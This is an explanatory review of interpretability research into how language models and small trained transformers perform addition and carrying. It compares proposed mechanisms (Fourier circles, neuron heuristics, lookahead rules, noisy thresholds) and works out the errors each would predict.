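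The researchers suggest, plausibly, that a network would use circles because even a very good straight line is too imprecise to tell a number from its neighbours. They fitted a line to GPT-J's representation of the numbers from 0 to 99, and the fit was excellent (an R² of 0.997, where 1 is perfect). But when they added by position along that line, fewer than 20% of sums up to 100 came out right, while GPT-J itself gets more than 80%.

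### An adding module in Llama

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found part of the missing mechanism while studying a different question. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though earlier research had shown that models represent the months on a circle of twelve, which Llama could have rotated to find the answer.

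The researchers trained an algorithm to find the small portion of the network's activity that holds a particular quantity, such as the sum. They then copied that portion from one prompt to another. When they copied it from "6+8=" to a question about months, Llama tended to answer February. When they copied it from the August question to an ordinary sum, Llama answered 14, or sometimes 114. If answers with an extra hundred count as correct, copying from months to sums gave the expected number more than 60% of the time. It never made Llama answer with a month.

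The same method worked on questions that Llama had got wrong, such as "twenty months after October". The copied activity produced the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of trials. In those cases, Llama had added correctly but failed to turn the result into a month. Someone who saw only the wrong month could easily have blamed the addition.

The model combines the two operands in layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's total. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%, and most of that loss came from sums of two large numbers. The researchers suspect they missed some neurons that handle long periods.

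The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron in a group pushes towards some point on the circle, and their combined push points to the sum's position. The group for period 2 has two neurons, one for odd sums and one for even sums. When both are switched off, some of Llama's probability moves from the right answer to the neighbouring numbers.

The circle with period 20 complicates the idea that a model combines an exact last digit with a rough size. On this circle, 85 and 95 are on opposite sides, although they end in the same digit. If the circle works as it should, it gives the model a fairly sharp way to tell apart two answers that differ by 10.

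Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account by the same team, suggests that Llama reuses its adding module because it has a limited number of weights. Claude's 6-and-9 feature, which Anthropic found active in tables and journal citations, is a similar case of reuse. Goodfire studied only one model and acknowledges that its explanation is incomplete. To steer Llama's answer by moving its activity around the circles, the team had to enlarge them to ten times their natural size, so other parts of the network probably also carry information about the sum.

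### Neurons that match Claude's features

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* also studied Llama 3.1 8B, looking for the addition features that Anthropic had reported in Claude. It tested the version trained for conversation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. It measured how much each neuron contributed to the answer on each sum, then scored how well that contribution separated, for example, sums ending in 7 from all other sums. A score of 1 or 0 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means none.

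For each of the ten last digits, at least one neuron scored above 0.9 or below 0.1. Plotted on a grid, these neurons produce the same evenly spaced diagonal lines as Claude's "sum ends in 5" feature. A search for other remainders found one neuron that tracks whether the sum is odd and one that tracks whether it is divisible by 5, but nothing stood out for division by 3, 7 or 9, as expected from the circles, whose periods all fit a decimal system.

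Neurons for the tens digit were also common, but their plots were noisier. The paper suggests that these neurons may track the approximate size of the sum rather than its tens digit, which would make them the counterpart of Claude's magnitude pathway.

Existing automatically generated descriptions of these neurons, based on examples of ordinary text, gave little hint of their role in addition. The description of one neuron that tracks sums ending in 7 was about years such as 2017 and 1797 in passages on American presidents. The description of a neuron for sums with a 6 in the tens place mentioned Lyndon B. Johnson, who was president in the 1960s.

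The match with Claude is partial. The search covered neurons that respond to some property of the sum, but not lookup neurons like Claude's 6-and-9 feature, so it doesn't show that Llama has a memorised addition table.

### A circuit for each digit

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic: Language Models Solve Math Digit by Digit*, report a different division of the work, with separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer. When they intervened on one group, the corresponding digit of the model's answer changed. They found such groups in models of different sizes, both those that give every digit its own token and those that read a multi-digit number as one token.

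This sounds more like column addition than anything else in this section, but the groups can't be fully independent. In 36 + 59, whatever sets the tens digit must depend partly on the units, which it could do through a carry or an estimate of the whole sum. Interfering with the neurons for the tens digit would change that digit in either case, so the intervention can't distinguish the two.

### Are these rival accounts?

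The researchers mostly describe the accounts as compatible. Nikankin and colleagues call the Fourier features "only a partial view" and say many of the heuristics they identified rely on these features. Kantamneni and Tegmark write that the Clock "could be one method of an ensemble", and mention that Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in Llama unlike any they had seen in GPT-J. Feucht and colleagues present their 28 neurons as the mechanism behind the circles others described.

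In many cases the accounts seem to describe the same neurons in different words. One neuron in the bag, in layer 17 of Llama 3 8B, is active when an operand leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. On the circle with period 5, those numbers are all at 144 degrees. A neuron that responds to that position will look like a remainder rule on a grid of sums, and Nikankin and colleagues would label it as one. Likewise, the odd and even neurons in Llama's adding module can be described either as remainder rules or as a circle with two positions.

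Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons are organised. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that there is no robust algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that models trained on ordinary text learn complex mathematical algorithms. The knockout experiments can't settle this. Suppose a few middle layers compute the sum on circles, and later layers only translate it into a token. A later neuron that favours answers between 150 and 180 would then be part of the translation, but it would still look like a heuristic, and switching it off would still cause errors on problems with answers in that range.

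The results from Llama's layer 18 make this two-stage picture plausible, because a small, orderly set of neurons accounts for most of what that layer contributes to addition. But the picture doesn't explain some findings, such as the neurons for equal operands. Most likely, models add using an organised core mechanism supported by many less orderly parts, in proportions that differ between models.

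The accounts also conflict over the role of attention layers. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the computation of remainders to them, while the other groups find that attention mainly moves information and that neurons do the adding. GPT-2-XL's extra training might explain the difference, but nobody has tested this.

Even the two studies of GPT-J are hard to compare. Nikankin and colleagues gave it bare sums of numbers up to 300, and it got 23% right. Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it two-digit sums with an instruction to output only a number, and it got 80.5% right. When searching for the important parts of the model, both groups left out the problems it got wrong, so their findings mainly describe how GPT-J gets sums right.

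Most of these findings also come from numbers short enough to be a single token. Llama 3 encodes any number up to 999 as one token, but Google's Gemma 2 9B gives every digit its own token. Kantamneni and Tegmark expect such a model to need further steps to combine the digits, and Nikankin and colleagues say their own type of analysis might give different results for one.

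## When do networks learn to carry, and where does it fail?

A network that writes one digit per token has to anticipate carries before it writes the leading digit. Researchers understand this case best in small transformers trained only on arithmetic. In these, they can write down the network's procedure, work out which sums it should get wrong, and check whether the network gets them wrong.

### A network with one layer

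Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a transformer with one attention layer and one layer of neurons to add two five-digit numbers. Each digit was a token, and the answer always had six digits, so the answer to 11111 + 22222 was written as 033333. Training used about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums, so the network can't have relied on memorized answers.

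The network computes the answer digits largely separately, in what Quirke and Barez call streams. During training, the error on each digit fell along its own curve. When the researchers switched off the attention heads at one token position, the resulting errors were mostly in a single answer digit.

For a digit in the middle of the answer, such as the thousands, three attention heads each fetch one column of the question:

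- From the thousands column, the network needs the last digit of the raw sum, which has ten possible values.
- From the hundreds column, it needs to know whether the raw sum is 10 or more, exactly 9, or less than 9.
- From the tens column, it needs to know only whether the raw sum is 10 or more.

That makes 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, and Quirke and Barez think the neurons have memorised the right digit for each one, though they didn't test this. When they switched off the head for the digit's own column on sums without carries, the loss (the error score that training reduces) rose from 0.05 to 3.7. Switching off either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08.

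The resulting rule looks ahead two columns. The network adds a carry to a column if the next column to the right has a raw sum of 10 or more, or if that column has a raw sum of 9 and the one after it has 10 or more. This is enough for 147 + 255, where the tens column sums to 9 and the units column to 12, so the hundreds digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

The rule fails when a carry has to pass through two columns that each sum to 9. In 445 + 555, the raw sums are 10 in the units, 9 in the tens and 9 in the hundreds. The network uses only the hundreds and tens columns to write the thousands digit. The hundreds sum to 9 and the tens produce no carry by themselves, so the thousands digit comes out as 0. The other digits are correctly 0, so the final answer is 0 instead of 1,000.

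Quirke and Barez found that the network had a low loss on sums like 45 + 55 and a high loss on sums like 445 + 555. A second network, with a different random starting point, a different training method and a slightly different answer format, had the same weakness.

The rule also predicts how often the network should fail. A column of random digits has a 45% chance of a raw sum of 10 or more and a 10% chance of a raw sum of 9. A five-digit sum has three places where two 9s can follow a carry, so the predicted failure rate is 3 × 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.35%. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, later tested a one-layer network of this design on a million sums, and it got 12,621 wrong, or 1.26%. If those sums had random digits, the prediction closely matches the result.

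The later paper gives 901 as the network's answer to 555 + 446, but the rule gives 1. To answer 901, the network would have to miss a carry through a single column of 9. A network that always did so would fail on about 17% of sums, so the example is probably a mistake or an exception.

### Two layers and a third state

Training the one-layer network on more cascades made it learn faster but didn't reduce its final loss. Adding attention heads didn't reduce the final loss either, but adding a second layer did. Quirke and colleagues later trained 46 small networks on addition, subtraction or both. They altered 60% of the training problems to make rare cases such as cascades more common.

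Of the 46 networks, 29 made fewer than 10 errors in a million problems. The two-layer networks trained only on addition made between 0 and 3 errors per million on numbers of 5 to 13 digits, 199 on 14 digits, and 10 on 15 digits. These networks could solve sums such as 555555555 + 444444448, where the carry from the units has to pass through eight columns that each add up to 9.

Quirke and colleagues examined the accurate networks and worked out a procedure that runs from left to right. It gives each column one of three states:

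| Raw sum of the column | State | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | 0 | No carry, whatever comes from the right |
| 10 or more | 1 | A carry, whatever comes from the right |
| 9 | U | Uncertain |

The units column is never uncertain, because nothing comes into it. To find a carry, the procedure combines the states of neighbouring columns. If the left one is 0 or 1, it stands. If it is U, the state of the column to its right replaces it:

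combine(*X*, *Y*) = *Y* if *X* = U, and *X* otherwise.

In 445 + 555, the states are U for the hundreds, U for the tens and 1 for the units. Combining the first two gives U, and combining that with the units gives 1, so the thousands digit of the sum, 1000, is correctly 1. However many columns sum to 9, the first column from the left that doesn't determines the carry.

The researchers found the parts that this procedure needs in all 27 of the accurate networks that could add. In four networks they also copied internal activity from one sum to another. When the two sums differed only in the carry that mattered, exactly the affected answer digit changed. When the carry was the same, the digit stayed the same. In a five-digit network, keeping the 48 parts they had identified, out of 152, and setting the rest to their average values preserved 94% of the accuracy. A random set of 48 parts preserved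 none. (A harsher version of the test preserved 62%.)

This is much firmer evidence for a mechanism than anything available for a large language model, though some of it is incomplete. Quirke and colleagues didn't establish that any single attention head picks out the deciding column. They also don't claim that their findings transfer to frontier models, and they cite Anthropic's work on Claude as evidence that such models add differently.

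In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) found a similar division of work in other small networks. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each column. In the second layer, attention determines which columns need a carry, and neurons then add it. Kruthoff also reports evidence of this arrangement in three language models with 7 billion weights, but calls it only suggestive.

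### What networks learn first

The one-layer network first improved at adding digits without a carry, and later at using a carry from the next column. Its performance on cascades remained erratic throughout training. This order is unsurprising because a network can't use a carry correctly until it can add the digits in the column, and random sums contain few cascades to learn from.

*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that transformers trained on addition learn the leading digit of the answer first and the lower digits later, the reverse of the schoolbook order. A network can get the leading digit nearly right without carrying, because when adding two numbers, a missed carry changes a digit by only one.

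The format of the problem can matter as much as the amount of training. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a small network learned to multiply, which requires much larger carries than addition. It got 89% of products exactly right with spaces between the digits and 1% without them. With spaces, almost all the remaining errors were plus or minus one.

### One-digit lookahead

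General-purpose models learn from ordinary text, where nobody has deliberately added cascades. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, researchers at the German Research Center for AI and Saarland University propose that these models use a simpler rule than even the one-layer network. To write a digit of the answer, the rule works like this:

1. Add the digits in the current column to get its raw sum.
2. Take the raw sum *t* of the next column to the right and ignore everything beyond it.
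3. Calculate the carry out of that column twice, once as if no carry came into it and once as if the largest possible carry did. With two operands, these are ⌊*t*/10⌋ and ⌊(*t* + 1)/10⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.
4. If the two results agree, use that carry. If they differ, choose between them at random, with equal chances.
5. Add the carry to the raw sum and write the last digit of the total.

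With two operands, the results differ only when *t* is 9. In 147 + 255, the hundreds column has a raw sum of 3 and the tens column has a raw sum of 9, so the tens produce a carry only if the units do. The rule ignores the units when computing the hundreds digit, so it picks 3 or 4 at random. For the tens digit, it uses the units, which have a raw sum of 12, so the carry is certain and the digit is 0. The units digit is 2. The rule therefore gives the correct answer, 402, half the time and 302 the other half.

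In 302, the model missed a carry in a column that summed to exactly 10. This is a close carry error, which closed models also make on long sums.

The rule gets worse with more operands because larger carries are possible. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits sum to 28, and the ones column could carry up to 3. From the tens digits alone, the tens column could therefore carry either 2 or 3. With four operands, 9 of the 37 possible raw sums are ambiguous in this way.

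### The evidence for it

The researchers tested Mistral-7B, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 8B. Mistral and Gemma 2 write one digit per token, and Llama 3 writes up to three. The problems had between 2 and 11 operands of three digits each, with 5,000 problems for each number of operands. An early version of *The Lookahead Limitation*, which used the older Gemma-7B, lists how often the models got the whole answer right without a worked example. The second column of this table shows how often the rule should get the first digit right:

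| Operands | First digit right under the rule | Llama 3 8B | Gemma-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 99.2% | 96.5% | 93.4% |
| 3 | 92.9% | 95.5% | 66.4% | 64.9% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 59.5% | 37.6% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 25.9% | 15.1% | 20.4% |
| 6 | 77.3% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 5.5% |
| 7 | 71.9% | 5.8% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

The researchers claim a close match only for the first digit, where they treat the rule's accuracy as an upper limit on Mistral's and Gemma's. Limited lookahead can't explain most of the sharp drop in whole-answer accuracy. Mistral got the last digit right in 95% of sums of two numbers, 49% with five and 23% with seven, although the last digit never depends on a carry. Adding a long list of digits is evidently hard for these models in itself.

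Sums with two operands test the rule better. The researchers wrote five sets of 100 problems that differ in where carries occur, and measured how often each model got the hundreds digit right:

| Type of sum | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
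| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens are 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 | 77% | 68% | 94% |
| Tens are 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 71% | 75% | 80% |

Accuracy drops only in the last two rows, where the tens column is 9, as the rule predicts. But Llama 3 8B got 100% on both rows. It writes a three-digit answer as one token, so it always has to compute all three columns at once.

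To test Llama's lookahead, the researchers used six-digit numbers, whose sums it writes as two tokens. The last digit of the first token is the thousands digit, and it depends on columns in the second token. Accuracy on that digit fell sharply when a carry started in the tens and passed through hundreds digits that sum to 9, as in 111382 + 111634. The larger Llama 3 70B got the thousands digit right in 48% of such sums. But it got only 67% right when the carry came directly from the hundreds, which the lookahead rule handles, and 79% when there were no carries. The 70B results therefore fit the rule less well than the researchers suggest.

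They also looked for the missing information inside the networks, training probes on 4,500 sums and testing them on 500 others. The probes read the network's activity just before the model wrote the hundreds digit. In Mistral and Gemma 2, the probes found the answer's hundreds digit reliably and its tens digit fairly often. They found the units digit at most 24% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing.

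The probes tested for the units digit, but to write the hundreds digit, a network needs only information about whether the units column produces a carry. The small networks studied by Quirke and colleagues use this kind of reduced information, and a probe for the units digit could miss it.

An experiment on Gemma 2 9B shows more directly that the tens column affects the hundreds digit. The researchers used the digit-specific neurons their group had already identified, which in this model exist for the hundreds and tens but not the units. They ran the model on 347 + 231 = 578, which needs no carry, and replaced the activity of its tens neurons with their activity on 347 + 482, where 4 + 8 produces a carry into the hundreds. If these neurons transmit the carry, the model's hundreds digit should change from 5 to 6. Over 200 such tests, the probability of the original digit fell by 49.6 percentage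 points, and that of the next higher digit rose by 48.8 points.

In this example, 6 isn't the hundreds digit of either answer (the second sum is 829), so the intervention added a carry rather than copying a digit. This is good evidence for a carry pathway from the neighbouring column. The researchers didn't test whether information from the units can also reach the hundreds digit, so there may be other pathways.

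### Some models use more than one column

The results for sums whose tens digits add up to 9 suggest that a model can use the units when deciding whether to carry into the hundreds. These sums need that carry only if the units produce one, as they do in 246 + 155 but not in 256 + 142. A model that ignored the units couldn't tell the two types apart. If it carried in some proportion *p* of these sums, it would be right in *p* of the first type and 1 − *p* of the second, so the two accuracies would add up to 100% whatever *p* is. The actual totals are 148% for Mistral, 143% for Gemma 2 2B and 174% for Gemma 2 9B.

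The researchers say Gemma 2 9B scores high on cascades because it tends to add a carry when unsure. But a model that added a carry 94% of the time without using the units would get only 6% of the other type right, and Gemma got 80%. These models must be using the units to some extent, even if unreliably.

The rule's predicted accuracy of 97.4% is also slightly too high. That figure is correct only if all 19 possible raw sums are equally likely, but with random digits a sum of 9 occurs 10% of the time, so the rule should get about 95% of first digits right. Gemma 2 9B got 98.8%, more than a model limited to one column should get.

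After a wrong first digit, the remaining digits in these two examples brought the total closer to the right answer than the rule would have. For 246 + 155, which is 401, a model that wrongly started with 3 wrote 391. The rule gives 301, because the units column carries into the tens. For 256 + 142, which is 398, a model that wrongly started with 4 wrote 400, where the rule gives 498. By analogy, the likely mistake on 147 + 255 is 392 rather than 302, and 392 is also what a child who drops carries would write.

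Other researchers describe mechanisms that use more than the next column to the right. *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a few attention heads in the middle layers that control carries, with different heads handling carries of different lengths. It attributes failures on long sums to these heads not focusing on the whole sequence. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes a noisy threshold, in which the model estimates the combined value of all the columns to the right and rounds it down to get the carry. Either mechanism could explain why models do better than chance when the next column sums to 9.

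### Algorithm or shortcut

A carry algorithm uses every column that can affect a digit, however many 9s lie between them. A shortcut uses a fixed number of columns and is right whenever those columns determine the carry. On most sums, the two give the same answer. With random digits, looking ahead one column leaves the carry undetermined about 10% of the time, two columns 1%, and three columns 0.1%. The one-layer network got nearly 99% of its sums right, and only sums with a run of 9s revealed its shortcut.

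The general-purpose models are harder to classify. Their accuracy drops where a shortcut would fail, but by less than the one-digit rule implies. They may use an imprecise version of the full calculation, or several shortcuts that sometimes give different answers.

A network that carries correctly may have learned to do so only for numbers of a certain length. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on numbers of up to five digits until the networks got every test sum of that length right. Networks that marked each token with its absolute position in the sequence got at most 3.1% of six-digit sums right and no ten-digit sums. The best network that used the relative distances between tokens got 98.3% of fifteen-digit sums right. Jelassi and colleagues explain that a network using absolute positions has to learn the rules of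 addition separately for each position, so training on five columns doesn't teach it how to add the sixth.

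## What mistakes would each mechanism produce?

Researchers have mostly tried to explain how models get sums right. Only the lookahead rule and the noisy threshold come with a formula for the mistakes, so this section uses small models to work out the mistakes the other accounts would produce. These models are illustrations made for this comparison and are much simpler than any real network. Their noise levels are assumptions unless the text names a source.

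Most of the examples add two two-digit numbers, and *s* is the sum of the units digits, so *s* is 15 in 36 + 59. With random digits, *s* is 10 or more in 45% of additions, exactly 9 in 10% and exactly 10 in 9%.

A network with its randomness turned off always gives the same answer to the same sum. A "5% chance" of error therefore means that it gets about 5% of similar sums wrong, not that it gets a given sum wrong 5% of the time.

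### An exact last digit and a rough size

In Anthropic's account, Claude computes the last digit of a sum exactly and its size approximately. Suppose the error in the size estimate follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Claude then writes the number with the right last digit that is closest to the estimate.

For 36 + 59 the candidates are 85, 95 and 105. The network picks a wrong one only if the estimate is off by more than 5, and the chance of that is

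P(wrong) = 2*Q*(5/σ)

Here *Q*(*z*) is the chance that a bell-curve quantity lies more than *z* standard deviations above its average, and the factor of 2 counts misses in both directions. With σ = 2 the network gets about 1.2% of sums wrong, and with σ = 3 about 9.6%. A mistake of 20 requires a miss of more than 15, which at σ = 3 happens less than once in a million sums. So nearly every mistake is 10 too high or 10 too low, and the two are equally likely.

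The formula doesn't contain *s*, so a sum with no carry, such as 31 + 42, is as likely to go wrong as one with a carry, such as 36 + 59.

Claude's estimate seems to be better than either of these. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed Claude's 6-and-9 feature, the answer spread over a range of about 5. Five equally likely neighbouring numbers have a standard deviation of about 1.4, for which the formula gives 4 mistakes in 10,000 sums. This conversion is crude, but the result is consistent with Claude 3.5 Haiku's perfect score on two-digit sums.

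The prediction changes if the estimate leaves out part of the input. Suppose it uses only the tens digits and adds 9, the average value of *s*. For 36 + 59, the estimate is 30 + 50 + 9 = 89. The nearest number ending in 5 is 85, so the network answers 85 instead of 95. For 41 + 32, the estimate is 79, and the nearest number ending in 3 is 83, so the network answers 83 instead of 73.

This version always answers 10 too high when *s* is 3 or less and 10 too low when *s* is 15 or more. Those cases make up 20% of sums, and another 10%, where *s* is 4 or 14, are ties. A network that gets nearly all two-digit sums right can't be working this way. Claude's features for numbers "near 36" and "near 57" also suggest that its estimate takes some account of the units.

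Other shortcuts produce errors on other sums. For example, rounding both numbers in 33 + 23 to the nearest ten gives an estimate of 50. The nearest number ending in 6 is 46, but the right answer is 56. So the two-pathway account predicts errors in different places depending on how the model estimates the sum.

The last-digit pathway could also fail while the estimate works. The answer would then be close to the right one but end in the wrong digit. For 36 + 59, the model might answer 93 or 96 instead of 95.

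### A lost carry

If a network adds column by column and loses the carry from the units column, its answer is 10 too low. This can happen only when *s* is 10 or more. If the network always lost the carry, it would get 45% of two-digit sums wrong. If it lost one carry in ten, it would get 4.5% wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the sums that need a carry. It would answer 10 too high only if it also added carries that don't exist, which could happen only when *s* is 9 or less.

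This prediction assumes that the network computes a separate carry that it can lose. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of finding mechanisms inside language models, tests the hypothesis that models add two-digit numbers using a separate "carry-the-one" variable, and the results differed between models. *MIB* attributes the difference to the fact that only Llama 3.1 reads a multi-digit number as a single token, and raises the possibility that some models have no carry variable.

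*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate groups of neurons for each digit, which could also produce a wrong tens digit. If the tens group failed while the units group worked, 95 might become 85, but it might equally become 65 or 25. That account gives no reason for the error to depend on *s*. It also gives no reason for an error of 10 to be more likely than an error of 30, unless the group's mistakes tend to land on neighbouring digits.

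### A noisy threshold

*The Shape of Addition* proposes that a model estimates the carry potential, written Φ, with some noise and then rounds it down. With two operands,

Φ = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + *r*₃/1000 + …

where *r*₁ is the raw sum of the next column to the right, *r*₂ is the raw sum of the column after that, and so on. The whole-number part of Φ is the carry. If δ is the part after the decimal point and σ is the noise, the chance of a wrong carry is

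P(wrong) = *Q*(δ/σ) + *Q*((1 − δ)/σ)

The first term is the chance of missing a carry and the second is the chance of adding a false one. Both are tiny when Φ is near a half and large when Φ is near a whole number. The researchers call the resulting curve a bathtub. They fitted it to Qwen3-4B, an open model with single-digit tokens, and got σ ≈ 0.05, which is half a unit in the raw sum of the next column.

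For the tens digit of a two-digit sum, Φ is simply *s*/10, so the predictions are easy to list:

- When *s* is 10, as in 47 + 23, Φ is exactly 1 and the model misses the carry half the time. It answers 60 instead of 70.
- When *s* is 11, it misses the carry about 2% of the time.
- When *s* is 9, as in 46 + 23, it adds a false carry about 2% of the time and answers 79 instead of 69.
- For any other *s*, errors are very rare. (Taken literally, the formula also gives a 50% error rate when *s* is 0, because the noise can push the estimate below zero. A carry of −1 makes no sense, so these illustrations count it as no carry.)

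This model gets about 4.9% of two-digit sums wrong, and more than 90% of its mistakes occur when *s* is exactly 10.

The 50% figure is a problem for the account, since good models get 47 + 23 right. The figure doesn't depend on σ, because any noise, however small, pushes a value that sits exactly on the threshold below it half the time. A network could avoid the problem by rounding at 0.95 instead of 1, as two-digit sums never produce a Φ between 0.9 and 1. In long sums Φ almost never lands exactly on a whole number, so the researchers' data wouldn't show the difference between the two thresholds.

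Their noise level also comes from a harder task, adding three ten-digit numbers. The fitted σ rose to 0.12 with four numbers and 0.25 with five, and they say longer numbers raise it too, so short sums of two numbers probably have less noise. They also found that the first and last digits of the answer didn't follow the same pattern as the digits between them. This makes it risky to apply the formula to sums of two-digit numbers, whose answers have at most one digit between the first and last.

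### One-digit lookahead

The rule in *The Lookahead Limitation* makes no mistakes on two-digit sums. The tens digit depends only on the units column, which is exactly the column that the rule uses. (The published formula, read literally, would also guess when the units add up to 9. But nothing can carry into the last column, so there is nothing to guess.)

With three-digit numbers whose sum also has three digits, the rule gets about 5% of hundreds digits wrong. These errors occur only when the tens digits add up to 9, and they make the answer 100 too high or too low.

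If the later digits compensate, as they did in the open models' answers, 147 + 255 gives 392 instead of 302. That answer is only 10 too low, and a single lost carry could produce the same error, as could an exact last digit combined with a slightly low estimate.

### Two sums that separate the carry accounts

In both 147 + 255 = 402 and 154 + 252 = 406, the tens column adds up to 10 and produces a carry to the hundreds. In the first sum, the tens column reaches 10 only with a carry from the units, while in the second the tens digits add up to 10 by themselves.

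One-digit lookahead can fail only on the first sum, because a raw sum of 10 makes the carry certain.

The noisy threshold can fail on both. For the first sum, Φ is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, and the chance of missing the carry is *Q*(0.02/0.05) = *Q*(0.4), or about 34%. For the second, Φ is 1.0 + 0.06 = 1.06, and the chance is *Q*(1.2), or about 12%. The following table adds two sums in which the right hundreds digit needs no carry:

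| Sum | Raw sum of the tens | Carry from the units | Φ | Lookahead: chance of a wrong hundreds digit | Noisy threshold: chance of a wrong hundreds digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 245 = 392 | 8 | 1 | 0.92 | 0% | 5% |
| 142 + 253 = 395 | 9 | 0 | 0.95 | 50% | 16% |
| 147 + 255 = 402 | 9 | 1 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| 154 + 252 = 406 | 10 | 0 | 1.06 | 0% | 12% |

The noisy threshold's error rates depend on σ. At σ = 0.12, the chances of a mistake on 147 + 255 and 154 + 252 are 43% and 31%, and at σ = 0.01 they are 2% and practically zero. At any noise level, though, 147 + 255 is harder because its Φ is closer to 1. If a model made mistakes on sums like 154 + 252 much more often than on sums with no carry, one-digit lookahead couldn't be the whole explanation.

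A network that drops every carry would give 382, 395, 392 and 306 for these four sums. It would get the second one right, because that sum has no carries, and it would always get the last one wrong.

Researchers who study closed models have sometimes put all these cases in one category. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) call the first wrong digit in an answer a close carry error if it is 1 too small and the next column to the right, including any carry into it, adds up to 10, or if it is 1 too large and that column adds up to 9. In all four sums in the table, the tens column adds up to 9 or 10, so a hundreds digit that was wrong by 1 in the expected direction would always be a close carry error.

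Bie and colleagues also offer a simpler description, in which a model fails on each close carry independently with the same chance *p*. A sum with *n* close carries is then correct with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This makes 147 + 255 and 154 + 252 equally hard, whereas the lookahead rule predicts error rates of 50% and 0%, and the noisy threshold predicts 34% and 12%.

Overall accuracy would hardly distinguish these accounts. In long sums of two random numbers, the lookahead rule gets the carry into a typical column wrong 5% of the time, and the noisy threshold with σ = 0.05 gets it wrong about 3.9% of the time. Their mistakes also largely overlap, since about 70% of the noisy threshold's mistakes also occur where the next column has a raw sum of 9. Nearly all the rest occur where that raw sum is 8 or 10, so those cases are the ones worth examining to tell the two apart.

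### A bag of heuristics

In the account of Nikankin and colleagues, a mistake happens when the neurons for some rules stay inactive or push too weakly and another number ends up with the highest score. A toy version for 36 + 59 has five rules, each of which adds one point to every number that fits it:

1. The sum is between 70 and 99.
2. The sum is between 90 and 119.
3. The sum is odd.
4. The sum ends in 5.
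5. The sum leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7.

The right answer, 95, fits all five rules and gets 5 points. If the neurons for rules 2 and 4 stay inactive on this sum, 95 ties at 3 points with 81, which is also odd, lies between 70 and 99 and leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. If the neurons for rules 2 and 5 stay inactive instead, 95 ties with 75 and 85. So the same bag can produce a mistake of 10, 14 or 20, depending on which neurons fail. In each case, the wrong answer shares the properties of the right one that the working rules detect.

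The mistakes should also fall in irregular patches. Neurons respond to particular operands, so a network might fail on 36 + 59 and get 37 + 58 right. It might even get 59 + 36 right, because a rule about the first operand doesn't apply to the second. The carry accounts can't explain these differences, because all three problems have the same raw sum in each column. Repeated failures on 36 + 59 but not on 59 + 36 would be evidence against a pure column method.

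This prediction is weak, however, because almost any set of errors fits it. Errors in irregular patches would support a bag of heuristics, but errors that all occurred when *s* was 10 wouldn't refute it, since a few badly tuned rules about the units digits could cause them. Predicting a particular wrong answer would require knowing how strongly each relevant neuron promotes each possible answer to that sum, which an outsider can't know.

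Even with the weights, the published labels are too coarse to predict the model's mistakes. They cover ranges, number patterns, and remainders on division by eleven different numbers, but Nikankin and colleagues tested only some possible values of each. They note that they would label a neuron active from 105 to 205 as one for 100 to 200. The labels are therefore least accurate at the edges of a range, where a rule would start to support the wrong numbers.

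### Circles that keep some remainders

If a network represents numbers on circles, as Kantamneni and Tegmark found, it can get the position right on one circle and wrong on another. The wrong answer would then have the correct remainder when divided by the period of the first circle. If the positions are right on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 but the network's estimate of the overall size is off, the answer has the correct last digit and is wrong by a multiple of 10. If the circle with period 2 is the only reliable short one, the answer has the correct parity but may be wrong by 2 or 4, such as 93 or 97 instead of 95 for 36 + 59.

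Scoring each candidate answer shows which mistakes are most likely. A candidate that is *d* away from the right sum scores cos(360° × *d*/*T*) on each circle with period *T*, and its total is the sum of these scores. The right answer scores 1 on every circle, and a little noise would most easily put the candidate with the next highest total first.

| Distance from the right answer | Score with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 | Score with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 |
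|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 1.12 | 3.06 |
| 2 | 1.49 | 3.27 |
| 5 | −0.05 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 3.81 | 3.12 |
| 20 | 3.31 | 3.50 |

With the four periods that Kantamneni and Tegmark used, a number 10 away from the right answer scores almost as high as the right answer, because the two differ only on the largest circle. Off-by-ten errors should then be by far the most common. With the six periods that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B, the right answer scores far higher than any other number, and an error of 20 is slightly more likely than an error of 10, because numbers 20 apart share the same position on the circle with period 20.

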